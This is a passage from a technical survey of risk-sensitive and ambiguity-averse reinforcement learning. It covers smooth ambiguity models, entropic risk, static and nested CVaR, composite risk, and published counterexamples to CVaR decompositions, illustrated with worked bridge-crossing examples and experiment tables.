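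The return objective cannot produce this preference. If red and black seem equally likely in urn B, both bets pay 100 with probability one half, so they have the same score under every U. Under the environment objective, each possible mix of balls is a separate environment. The expected prize for urn A is 50 in every environment, but for urn B it might be 30 in one and 70 in another, so a concave U favours urn A.

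Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use two functions. In the notation used here, the agent maximises

Σ ξ(μ) φ( E[u(R) | μ] )

The curvature of u sets the agent's attitude to risk when the odds are known, and the curvature of φ sets its attitude to not knowing the odds. If φ is linear, the result is the return objective with U = u, and if u is linear, it is the environment objective with U = φ. As φ becomes more and more concave, the agent comes to consider only the worst environment it thinks possible.

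Klibanoff and colleagues also show that an exponential φ corresponds to constant ambiguity aversion, so Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's entropic objective is the smooth ambiguity model with a linear u and constant ambiguity aversion. Portfolio research uses the version with two curved functions. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (2026) credits the first solution for an investor who learns about an unknown average growth rate to Bäuerle and Mahayni, who used one power utility for market risk and another for model risk.

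Unless φ is linear, the agent does not combine its belief about the environment and the odds within each environment into one overall probability. It can therefore prefer the random bridge to the unknown bridge even though both give a 10 with probability 0.6. This preference violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for gambles over returns, which require the agent to be indifferent between the two bridges.

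### Epstein's objection

Klibanoff and colleagues say a main advantage of their model is that it separates what the agent believes, described by ξ, from how much it dislikes ambiguity, described by φ. Epstein (2010) argues in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* that this separation fails.

His thought experiment uses two urns. A construction urn holds three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in unknown proportions. A ball drawn from it determines what goes into the main urn. If the label is r, the main urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If it is b, the main urn gets one red and two blue balls, and if it is g, one red and two green balls.

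People who dislike unknown odds should prefer a bet on r to a bet on b, and a bet on "b or g" to a bet on "r or g". But the model applies ordinary expected utility to bets on the label, because the label determines which probabilities are correct for the main urn. The first preference then implies that the agent thinks r is more likely than b, and the second implies that it thinks b is more likely than r.

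In a variant, the construction urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. The agent then learns that there are at least 20 each of b and g. By symmetry, it still gives each label a probability of one third, but a bet on blue should look better because the odds are less ambiguous. If ξ stays the same, φ must change, even though only the agent's information is different. Epstein concludes that researchers cannot measure φ in one setting and use it in another. The same would apply to a designer who tunes β on one task and reuses it elsewhere.

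Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein should have counted each possible composition of the construction urn as a separate hypothesis, because the agent does not know what that urn contains. In their example it holds six balls, two labelled r and the other four labelled b or g, so there are five possible compositions. The chance of drawing red from the main urn is one third under all five, while the chance of blue ranges from 1/9 to 5/9. An agent with any strictly concave φ therefore prefers to bet on red. The chance of drawing the label b ranges even more widely, from 0 to 2/3, so the agent likes that bet less than the bet on blue. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme compositions, which makes blue more attractive without any change in φ.

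Epstein had anticipated this move and objected that it makes the model's assumption untestable when the construction urn exists only in the agent's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that researchers can still test the assumption with physical urns. The reply resolves the paradox but confirms how much the predictions depend on the list of hypotheses. Epstein and his critics used the same φ and the same facts but reached different predictions because they listed different unknowns. A reinforcement-learning agent faces the same problem with the drawbridge.

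The original axioms also required preferences over bets on which probabilities are correct, and people rarely face such bets. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) instead derives the model from preferences over ordinary bets. It studies the case where the agent believes data could reveal the true probabilities.

### Caution as a pessimistic belief

Bäuerle and Rieder apply entropic risk to the expected cost in each environment, which is the environment objective with costs in place of returns. They use an identity that holds for negative β:

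(1/β) log Σ ξ(μ) exp(β E[R | μ]) = min over ξ′ of { Σ ξ′(μ) E[R | μ] + KL(ξ′, ξ)/|β| }

Here KL(ξ′, ξ) = Σ ξ′(μ) log(ξ′(μ)/ξ(μ)) measures how far an alternative belief ξ′ departs from ξ. The cautious agent behaves as if an opponent chose its belief to lower the expected return, subject to a penalty for departing from ξ. For the unknown bridge at β = −0.1, the opponent lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.36. The expected return falls to 3.56 and the penalty is 1.21, which add up to the 4.77 in the table.

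Under some continuity and compactness conditions, an optimal policy for the cautious agent is provably also optimal for a risk-neutral agent with a particular, more pessimistic belief, though finding that belief is a separate problem.

In their example, a statistician knows that a success probability is either 1/3 or 2/3. Each observation costs 1 and a wrong final answer costs 10. She initially gives the value 1/3 a probability of 0.1. With β = −0.1, she acts like a risk-neutral statistician who gives it a probability of 0.232. She still collects no data, because another observation is worth its cost only when the belief in 1/3 lies between 13/30 and 17/30. Stronger risk aversion moves the belief towards that range.

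CVaR has a similar interpretation, except that the opponent faces no penalty and instead cannot multiply the probability of any environment by more than 1/α. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, write the general problem as maximising ρ(E[R | μ, π]), where ρ is any risk measure over environments. Setting ρ to the worst case gives robust MDPs, and setting it to value at risk gives percentile optimisation, two models that researchers had developed separately.

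### Composite risk

The environment objective uses a plain average within each environment. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *SENTINEL*, replace it with a second risk measure:

composite risk = ρ_E( ρ_A(R | μ) )

The agent first computes ρ_A, the aleatory measure, from the returns in each environment. It then applies ρ_E, the epistemic measure, to the results across environments. If ρ_A is the mean, the result is the environment objective. If both measures are entropic with the same β, the inner logarithm and the outer exponential cancel, and the result is the return objective. Giving the two measures different values of β produces objectives in between.

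CVaR does not simplify in this way. For the mixed bridge with α = 0.5 at both levels, the worst half of returns averages 8 in A and 0 in B. The worst half of the belief contains all of B's 0.4 probability and 0.1 from A, so the composite value is (0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 8)/0.5 = 1.6. Applying CVaR directly to the overall distribution of returns gives 2.

Earlier methods added an epistemic variance and an aleatory variance, each with its own weight. This sum can be the same whether the better or the worse environment has the more variable returns. Suppose two environments are equally likely, with mean returns of 8 and 4. In one version, the better environment always returns 8 and the worse one returns 0 or 8 with equal probability. In another, the worse environment always returns 4 and the better one returns 4 or 12 with equal probability. Each variance is the same in both versions, so any weighted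 sum of the two is as well. Composite CVaR with α = 0.5 at both levels is 0 in the first version and 4 in the second.

Eriksson and colleagues also prove that additive risk is a special case of composite risk in which ρ_E is the mean. For the mixed bridge, that would give 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, far above the overall CVaR of 2. But the proof relies on a particular definition of the aleatory term and covers only coherent measures, so it does not apply to a weighted sum of variances, which does depend on epistemic uncertainty.

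A numerical test on mixtures of 100 normal distributions compared both approaches with the overall CVaR. The additive version always understated the risk, especially for α of 0.5 or less, and the composite version came closer. Composite CVaR can still overestimate or underestimate overall CVaR, so a designer who wants the overall figure is better off computing it directly. For example, suppose a bridge always fails in one environment, which has probability 0.1, and fails a third of the time otherwise. Its overall CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2, but its composite CVaR is 2.67.

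The SENTINEL algorithm trains several neural networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for every action. Each network is trained on a random subset of the data, on average a third of it, so the networks' disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. The algorithm computes CVaR within each network's distribution and then across the networks, weighting each network by how closely its predictions match the group's.

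The main experiment used a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. An episode ended after a crash or 40 time steps. Every version of SENTINEL used four networks. The table shows averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps each.

| Agent | Average return | Average of worst quarter | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, risk-neutral | 25.96 | 19.50 | 840 |
| Weighted sum of variances (UA-DQN) | 24.46 | 16.90 | 1,061 |
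| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.56 | 20.88 | 617 |
| SENTINEL, additive CVaR | 26.82 | 21.54 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, composite CVaR | 27.43 | 24.16 | 341 |

Composite CVaR nearly halved the number of crashes compared with the additive version, and the difference is large relative to the standard errors of 44 and 128. Additive CVaR had no fewer crashes than the risk-neutral version. The composite agent also earned the highest average return, which is unusual for a cautious agent. Eriksson and colleagues attribute this to a reward function that already penalises unsafe driving, so the test does not show how much return an agent loses by being cautious when safety and reward conflict. The test also did not include an agent that applies CVaR to the overall distribution of returns, so it does not show whether the two separate levels are necessary.

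On a pole-balancing task, combinations of standard deviation, CVaR and another coherent measure performed about equally well. The choice of measure at each level may therefore matter less than using a measure at both levels.

### CVaR of the whole return

Rigter and colleagues' agent solves the Bayes-adaptive problem, but it maximises the CVaR of the total return across both the belief and the random transitions. This is the CVaR counterpart of the return objective.

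They describe the objective as a game against an adversary that tries to lower the agent's expected return. The adversary can multiply the prior probability of an environment by a factor δ(μ), and the probability of each transition t in that environment by a factor κₜ. The probabilities must still sum to 1, and for every environment and every possible history,

δ(μ) × κ₁ × κ₂ × … × κ_H ≤ 1/α

where H is the number of steps. The lowest expected return that the adversary can force is exactly the CVaR.

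For the mixed bridge at α = 0.5, the limit is 2. One optimal choice for the adversary raises the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.7, a factor of 1.75, and the chance of failure in B from 0.85 to about 0.97, a factor of 1.14. The product of the two factors is 2, which reaches the limit for that outcome. With corresponding changes in A, the overall chance of a return of 10 falls to 0.2 and the expected return falls to 2. Composite CVaR with α = 0.5 at both levels would instead give the adversary separate limits of 2 for the belief and for the transitions.

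To plan step by step, the agent adds the remaining budget to its state as a number y, which starts at α. At each step, the adversary can multiply the probability of each next state by a factor of up to 1/y, and y is then multiplied by the factor for the state that occurs. This extends a method for known environments by Chow and colleagues. Later work found a flaw in CVaR decompositions of this kind, and the next section covers that flaw.

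The number of possible histories grows exponentially, so Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The tree alternates between three kinds of node:

- At an agent node, the search favours actions with high estimated returns or few previous trials.
- At an adversary node, it favours changes to the probabilities that lead to low estimated returns or that it has seldom tried.
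- At a chance node, it draws the next state from the altered probabilities and updates the belief.

The adversary has infinitely many options, so the search starts with a few and gradually adds more, using a statistical model of earlier results to pick promising ones. The search ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later action.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with 2,000 episodes each and a new environment drawn from the prior for each episode. In the betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 at each of six stages, without knowing its chance of winning. In the driving task, the agent crosses a road network with four types of road whose travel times it has to learn. The "averaged environment" method in the table optimises CVaR as if the prior's average probabilities were the true ones.

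| Method | Betting: mean | Betting: worst fifth | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: mean | Driving: worst fifth | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-maximiser | 59.36 | 17.07 | 0.00 | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| Tree search, α = 0.2 | 46.84 | 20.09 | 0.00 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Tree search, α = 0.03 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |
| Averaged environment, α = 0.2 | 39.86 | 19.33 | 0.00 | 36.64 | 20.42 | 4.20 |
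| Averaged environment, α = 0.03 | 15.72 | 10.45 | 0.00 | 30.13 | 26.11 | 20.65 |

In both tasks, caution lowered the average return by more than it raised the return in the worst episodes. In the driving task, the agent set to α = 0.2 lost 11.8 points of average return and gained 6.3 in the worst fifth of episodes. In the betting game, it lost 12.5 and gained 3.0, and that gain is only about twice its standard error. At α = 0.03, the agent almost never risked its money and finished with the 10 units it started with.

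Two other methods sometimes did slightly better than the tree search. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly by trial and error, scored 23.92 in the driving task at α = 0.03. Dynamic programming did better in the betting game at both levels, but it took 8,620 seconds to converge, and the researchers could not run it on the driving task. None of the methods used the environment objective, so the experiments do not show which objective is better.

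The averaged environment failed in the betting game because it removed the link between one loss and the next. Under the prior, the average chance of winning is 10/11, with most of the belief on very favourable games and a small part on bad ones. A loss is evidence of a bad game, so the predicted chance of winning falls to 5/11 after one loss. In the averaged environment, it stays at 10/11 however often the agent loses. The chance of losing the first three bets is then (1/11)³, or less than 0.1%, compared with about 3.5% under the actual belief. A planner concerned with the worst 3% of episodes would therefore treat three opening losses as a small part of that 3%, when they could fill all of it. As a result, the agent took bets that seemed safe and lost everything in at least 3% of episodes, for a score of 0.

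## Computing risk-sensitive policies in a known environment

When the agent knows its environment, the remaining uncertainty is aleatory, so the agent can be cautious only through the return objective. Finding the best policy is usually harder than in the risk-neutral case, because the ordinary Bellman equation relies on an additivity that most risk measures lack. Methods for known environments also matter for an agent that is still learning, because the Bayes-adaptive problem is a known environment whose states include beliefs.

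### The exponential recursion

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solved the problem for exponential utility. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent receives r now and a random amount F later. Then

E[exp(β(r + F))] = e^(βr) Σ P(s′ | s, a) E[exp(βF) | s′]

The present reward comes out as a factor, so past rewards never affect which action is best from now on. Improving the certainty equivalent of any next state also improves the total, so the agent can solve for each next state separately. Write W(s) for the highest entropic value of the remaining return from state s:

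W(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βW(s′)) }

This is the Bellman equation with an entropic average in place of the plain one.

For example, suppose an agent can approach a river through a valley or over a hill. The valley gives a reward of 4 and always leads to the river. The hill gives no reward and leads with equal probability to the river or to a village, where the agent collects 15 and stops. At the river, the agent chooses between a safe road, which gives 5, and a random bridge, which gives 10 with probability 0.6.

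With β = −0.1, the agent starts from the last decision. The bridge is worth 4.77, so the agent would take the road, and W(river) = 5. The valley is then worth 4 + 5 = 9, and the hill is worth

−10 × log(0.5e^(−0.5) + 0.5e^(−1.5)) = 8.80

The agent therefore takes the valley and then the road. Listing all four plans confirms the result.

| Plan | Mean return | Entropic value at β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
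| Valley, then road | 9.0 | 9.00 |
| Valley, then bridge | 10.0 | 8.77 |
| Hill, then road if at the river | 10.0 | 8.80 |
| Hill, then bridge if at the river | 10.5 | 8.63 |

A risk-neutral agent would make the opposite choice at both steps. For processes that never end, Howard and Matheson find the fixed policy with the highest certainty equivalent per step using policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

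### Discounting reduces caution over time

With a discount factor γ, the return from step t is Rₜ = rₜ + γRₜ₊₁. Multiplying by β gives βrₜ + (βγ)Rₜ₊₁, so the rest of the return has the risk parameter βγ instead of β. After t steps, the parameter is βγᵗ, and the recursion becomes

Wₜ(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/(βγᵗ)) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βγᵗ⁺¹ Wₜ₊₁(s′)) }

The value and the best action now depend on the step as well as the state. Suppose the agent repeatedly makes the trip to the river, with β = −0.12 and γ = 0.9.

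| Step t | Parameter βγᵗ | Value of the random bridge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.120 | 4.53 | road |
| 3 | −0.087 | 4.92 | road |
| 4 | −0.079 | 5.03 | bridge |
| 10 | −0.042 | 5.49 | bridge |

The agent takes the road the first four times and the bridge every time after that, although nothing about the river has changed. It switches because later rewards count for less, which lowers the stakes of later gambles, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious when the stakes are small. Jaquette (1976) had already shown in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* that the best policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, meaning that they can change with time.

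In practice, an agent can stop tracking time at some point. Moghimi and colleagues proved that switching to a fixed risk-neutral policy at step T costs an agent with entropic risk at most

|β| × (range of rewards)² × D² / 8

where D is the sum of all discount weights from step T onwards. In the river example, rewards range from 0 to 10. Switching after 40 steps gives D = 0.9⁴⁰/0.1 = 0.148, so the loss is at most 0.03.

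Whether caution should fade depends on why the designer discounts at all. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* credit the mathematician Peter Whittle with the point that the solution depends on how one interprets discounting. Suppose γ is the probability that the episode continues after each step, and rewards keep their full size. The expected return is the same as before, but the recursion becomes

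W(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log[ 1 − γ + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(βW(s′)) ] }

Here β stays constant, and the agent takes the road on every trip. A designer has to choose between the two interpretations unless they are risk-neutral.

### Utilities on the temporal-difference error

The exponential recursion requires the transition probabilities. If an agent has only samples, the logarithm biases its estimates. From a single sampled next state, the natural estimate of the entropic term is (1/β) log exp(βW(s′)), which equals W(s′). Averaging many such estimates gives the plain mean, so at β = −0.5 the agent would value the random bridge at 6 instead of 1.81. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, give this bias as the reason most work on entropic risk has assumed a known model. The agent can instead learn exp(βW), which needs no logarithm when there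 is no discounting, but the exponential of a long return can easily be too large or too small for a computer to store accurately.

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by modifying Q-learning. Standard Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After every step, it computes the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the latest evidence and the old estimate:

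d = r + γ max over a′ of { Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a)

Q-learning computes the error d, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate Q(s, a). It then moves Q(s, a) a small way in the direction of d. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply d by 1 − κ when it is positive and by 1 + κ when it is negative, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ makes the agent cautious because it gives worse-than-expected outcomes more weight than better-than-expected ones.

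Learning settles where the weighted errors average to zero. For one crossing of the random bridge, the value m solves

0.6(1 − κ)(10 − m) = 0.4(1 + κ)m

At κ = 0.5, m is 3.33, the same as the utility-based shortfall with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. The agent switches to the road when κ exceeds 0.2. Neuneier and Mihatsch state that the rule has exactly one solution for each κ, that Q-learning with a table of values converges to it, and that convergence slows as κ approaches −1 or 1. At κ = 1, the solution is the worst case.

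They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it rose. At κ = 0.9, the agent bought stock in only five of the possible situations, and at κ = 1 it never did. They then simulated 10,000 investment histories for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4, starting from a point where a crash was likely. The two higher values produced fewer losses than κ = 0, and the gains did not differ significantly. The test shows that the rule works as intended, but it gives little evidence about real investments because they invented the market.

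Shen and colleagues generalised the rule by applying any suitable increasing function u to d. They proved that the rule converges when the slope of u stays between two positive bounds and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Exponential functions violate the slope condition, so they have to be modified at extreme values of d.

These rules do not maximise the expected utility of the whole return. At each step, they apply a risk measure ρ to the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and that value already contains the risk measure from later steps:

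ρ( r₁ + γρ( r₂ + γρ( r₃ + … ) ) )

This is nested risk, whereas static risk applies ρ once to the total. Neuneier and Mihatsch did not claim to maximise a utility of the return, and left the connection to utility theory for future work. Some later descriptions are less careful. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Agents for Trading Markets* (2021) credits Shen and colleagues with a proof that the rule, with an exponential u, reaches the optimum of the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. Their theorem concerns the nested objective. With an exponential u, the rule solves

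Q(s, a) = (1/β) log E[ exp(β(r + γW(s′))) ]

with the same β at every step. If γ = 1, this is Howard and Matheson's recursion and the two objectives agree. With γ below 1, the static objective needs the shrinking parameter βγᵗ. At β = −0.12 and γ = 0.9, an agent using the rule would take the road forever and never switch to the bridge.

The rule may still describe people well, but a designer who cares about total returns needs a different argument for using it. Shen and colleagues had 30 volunteers play 80 rounds of an investment game with three decisions per round, then compared how well variants of Q-learning fitted their choices. On a score that penalises extra parameters, applying a utility function to d improved on standard Q-learning by 500 points, while applying one to each reward improved on it by only 23. Most volunteers were cautious about positive errors and risk-seeking about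 negative ones.

### Tracking a running total for CVaR

Under CVaR, the best action in a state can depend on what has already happened, and even on what could have happened but didn't. For example, an agent with α = 0.5 takes the road when the trip is certain. But if a coin toss decides between the trip and a free 10, the agent plans to take the bridge if it has to make the trip. A policy that depends only on the current state can't produce both choices.

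The optimized certainty equivalent offers a solution. For CVaR, the agent picks a target b and tries to keep its expected shortfall below that target small. It adds a variable y to the state, the part of the target that it has yet to earn. Write F(s, y) for the smallest expected shortfall from state s. Without discounting,

F(s, y) = min over a of { Σ P(s′ | s, a) F(s′, y − r(s, a)) }

At the end of the episode, F is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. The agent solves this for every y and then chooses the target at the start:

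CVaR = max over b of { b − F(s₀, b)/α }

At the river, the road leaves a shortfall of y − 5 when y is between 5 and 10, while the bridge leaves an expected shortfall of 0.4y. The bridge is therefore better only when y is above 8.33. If the trip is certain, the best target is 5 and the agent takes the road. With the coin toss, the best target is 10, so an agent that loses the toss still has all 10 to earn and takes the bridge. This policy's CVaR is 10 − (0.5 × 4)/0.5 = 6.

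An agent that has fallen behind its target may therefore take a gamble that it would refuse if it were ahead. This follows from the objective, but it may surprise a designer who chose CVaR to get a cautious system. The method gives the correct optimum, apart from rounding. Its main drawback is that y can take any value, so the agent has to solve for a fine grid of targets in each state. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that researchers have considered this inefficient in practice.

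### Tracking a risk level instead

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a popular alternative, which Rigter and colleagues later extended to unknown environments. It treats CVaR as a game against an adversary and tracks the remaining budget as a risk level α between 0 and 1. If the adversary changes the probability of a next state from p to ζ, the agent continues from that state with risk level αζ/p. Chow and colleagues claimed that a fine enough grid of risk levels would lead to the optimal policy.

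Hau and colleagues proved that this is wrong no matter how fine the grid is. Their counterexample has α = 0.5 and two equally likely starting states. In state 1, the agent chooses between a sure return of 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In state 2, it always receives 10.

The agent has only two deterministic policies, and randomising between them does not help. If it gambles in state 1, the worst half of outcomes consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half is all zeros and the CVaR is 0. The true optimum is therefore 0.

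The decomposition gives 4. Let ζ be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1, which in this example is also the agent's risk level there. The two policies then have the values

gamble: max{ 10 − 60ζ, 90ζ − 50 }

sure 0: 10 − 10ζ

In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst ζ for it. The worst ζ is 0.4 for the gamble, which gives −14, and 1 for the sure 0, which gives 0. In the decomposition, the agent sees its risk level before it chooses its action, so it can respond to ζ. It takes the sure 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and gambles when ζ is above it. The adversary's best choice is then ζ = 0.6, where both policies are worth 4.

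The method assumes that the order of these two choices makes no difference, which is called a saddle-point property. Here the order matters, and no policy achieves the value of 4. The two actions also tie at the level of 0.6, so a planner that breaks the tie in favour of the gamble gets a CVaR of −14. The decomposition correctly evaluates a policy that is fixed in advance, which may explain why the error went unnoticed.

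Entropic value at risk (EVaR) subtracts a penalty of log(1/α)/|β| from the entropic value at each negative β and takes the most favourable result. Hau and colleagues found a worse failure for this measure: its published risk-level decomposition can overstate the value even of a fixed policy. They corrected the formula for evaluating policies, but it still fails when the agent uses it to choose one. An agent can avoid the problem by solving the exponential recursion for many values of β and keeping the best result, since each of those problems is an ordinary expected-utility problem.

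The decomposition works for value at risk. The agent chooses both its policy and how to divide the risk level among the next states. It makes both choices to maximise its value, so their order does not matter.

The counterexample also applies to the Bayes-adaptive CVaR game of Rigter and colleagues. Hau and colleagues list that algorithm among those whose optimality they refute, and a short derivation supports their claim. A known environment is a Bayes-adaptive problem in which the belief is already certain. Suppose we add a starting state that leads to states 1 and 2 with equal probability. The adversary can raise the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, so the agent arrives there with a remaining budget of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. Because the agent chooses its action after it sees this budget, the game has a value of 4, while the true optimum is still 0.

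The flaw therefore means that solving the game exactly is not guaranteed to give the best policy. It does not affect the test scores that Rigter and colleagues reported, because those scores are averages over simulated episodes and do not use the planner's estimate of CVaR.

### Static against nested risk

Nested risk avoids the extra variables, so the agent needs only one value per state. With ordinary discounting, the best policy does not change with time. The agent has no reason to abandon its plan halfway, because it judges each later decision by the same rule it used when planning. *Beyond Expectation* proves that each update of the nested entropic recursion multiplies errors by at most γ, for both negative and positive β, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, proved convergence for a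 family of nested measures when the agent approximates its values instead of storing one for every state.

The drawback of nested CVaR is that it does not describe any particular set of episodes, which makes it hard to interpret. Static CVaR at α = 0.05, by contrast, is the average return in the worst 5% of episodes.

Static and nested CVaR can also lead to very different choices. Suppose the agent makes 100 undiscounted trips, and α = 0.5. Nested CVaR assigns each crossing of the random bridge a value of 2, so the agent takes the road every time and earns 500. A hundred crossings return 600 on average and fall short of 500 only about 2% of the time. Their static CVaR is about 561, so an agent that maximizes static CVaR would not choose the road every time. The choices differ because nested CVaR penalizes the risk of each trip separately and ignores how good and bad luck cancel out across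 trips.

However, nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the bridge has two gates. The first is open with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.8, so the overall chance of getting across is still 0.6. The agent learns about the second gate only after it passes the first. At α = 0.5, the second gate has a CVaR of 6. The worst half of outcomes at the first gate then consists of a 0.25 chance of 0 and a 0.25 chance of 6, which gives a nested value of 3. The static value is still 2, so nested CVaR rates the same gamble higher only because the outcome is revealed in two stages.

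Entropic risk without discounting has neither problem, because its static and nested versions are identical. With discounting, the two versions differ, but *Beyond Expectation* shows that for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap is at most proportional to |β| when β is small. The simpler nested recursion may therefore be an acceptable approximation for an only slightly cautious agent.

### General discounting

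Moghimi and colleagues extended the running-total method to any optimized certainty equivalent and to discount weights that do not shrink by a constant factor, such as hyperbolic discounting, where a reward at step t has weight 1/(1 + kt). These weights fall steeply at first and more slowly later, which matches some human choices better than a constant γ does. The agent tracks the time and its running total, learns the distribution of the remaining return, and works backwards from a known final step. It then searches over starting values of the total, which play the role of b.

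They illustrate the effect with a grid on which an agent commits to one of six targets. Targets further away take longer to reach. The two payoffs in each pair in the table are equally likely.

| Risk attitude | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | second: 70 or 0 | first: 40 or 0 |
| Entropic, β = −0.5 | third: 40 or 10 | fifth: 70 or 20 |
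| Entropic, β = −1.5 | fourth: a sure 20 | sixth: 40 or 30 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both cautious agents choose a more distant one. A designer therefore cannot set an agent's patience and caution independently and expect each to have a predictable effect.

For larger problems, the method learns return distributions for several constant discount factors and combines them with weights that change over time. Moghimi and colleagues trained it on 50 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with three runs per game. It did better in 39 games than a version that ignored the passage of time, and the median improvement was 18%. Both versions used hyperbolic discounting, so the result supports handling time correctly but provides little evidence about the value of risk measures.

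### Exponential utility with learned approximations

*Beyond Expectation* addresses the biased logarithm with a learned model q of the next state, which it uses to replace the entropic term with a lower bound that needs only samples. A second component then adjusts the policy by testing small random changes to it. The bound is exact only if q gives extra weight to the next states that matter most for risk, but training moves q towards the true transition probabilities.

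This undermines the method. The paper's analysis shows that once q is accurate, the algorithm does ordinary risk-neutral learning with a modified reward, βr − γH, where H measures how random the next state is. The algorithm then divides by β to compare policies, which gives r − (γ/β)H. With a negative β, the second term is a bonus for randomness, which a cautious agent should avoid. At β = −0.01, the bonus is almost 100 times H when γ is close to 1.

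In a grid world where the agent walks past a cliff, the average path over five runs was 17.0 steps at β = −0.01, 15.5 at β = 0 and 15.0 at β = 0.01. The cautious agent (β = −0.01) stayed furthest from the edge, but the experiment is hard to interpret because the grid's transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness came from the agent's own actions.

In a second test, the agent traded stocks daily. It trained on share prices from 2013 to 2019 and was tested on prices from 2021 to 2023.

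It managed a portfolio of ten large American companies and a stand-in for the rest of the market. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average return divided by its standard deviation.

| Method | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| β = −0.10 | +46% | −0.86 |
| β = −0.05 | +24% | −0.40 |
| β = −0.01 | +22% | 0.06 |
| β = 0 | −90% | −0.68 |
| β = 0.01 | −85% | −1.48 |
| CVaR with learned return distributions | +47% | 0.66 |

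Every cautious setting made money, and every other setting lost at least half of the investment. The collapse at β = 0 suggests that learning was unstable, since risk neutrality alone would not explain such a large loss. The figures for β = −0.10 and β = −0.05 are also puzzling, because a compounded gain requires a positive average return, and so a positive Sharpe ratio, unless the table averages over runs with very different results. The CVaR method, which learns the whole distribution of returns, did better than β = −0.01, the setting the researchers had selected using data from 2020.

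## Algorithms that apply a utility across possible environments

An agent that is still learning has many candidate environments to consider. Under the environment objective, it needs a single policy whose expected returns across those candidates have the highest average utility. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis proposed two algorithms for this in their 2019 preprint and kept both in the 2020 conference version. The first is a form of backward induction for problems small enough to store in tables, and the second is a policy gradient method that can handle continuous states.

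### One value table per environment

The backward induction extends a risk-neutral method from Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*. Both methods keep a separate table of values for each candidate environment but look for one policy, because the agent has to act before it knows which environment it is in. The 2019 version adds a utility function in the second step of each sweep:

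1. In every environment μ, compute the value of each action, Q_μ(s, a) = r_μ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, μ) V_μ(s′).
2. Average the utilities of these values under the belief, Q_ξ(s, a) = Σ ξ(μ) U(Q_μ(s, a)).
3. In each state, choose the action with the highest average.
4. In every environment's table, set V_μ(s) to the value of the chosen action, even where another action would be better.

For example, suppose the agent carries goods to the river before it crosses. Letters pay 3 in either environment. Rope pays 7 in B, where the bridge is out, and nothing in A. At the river, the agent chooses between the safe road and the unknown bridge. As before, the agent gives A a probability of 0.6. Let β = −0.05, with no discounting. Working backwards from the river, one sweep gives these values:

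| Choice | Value in A | Value in B | Average utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River: road | 5 | 5 | −15.58 | 5.00 |
| River: bridge | 10 | 0 | −15.28 | 5.39 |
| Start: letters, then bridge | 13 | 3 | −13.15 | 8.39 |
| Start: rope, then bridge | 10 | 7 | −12.92 | 8.75 |

At the river, the agent chooses the bridge because it has the higher average utility, so the river's value becomes 10 in A's table and 0 in B's. At the start, carrying letters has a higher average return than carrying rope, 9.0 against 8.8, but the agent carries rope because rope earns a reward in the environment where the bridge fails. Keeping separate tables makes this hedge possible. If the agent had stored only the certainty equivalent of 5.39 for the river, it would have valued rope at 7.90 and carried the letters.

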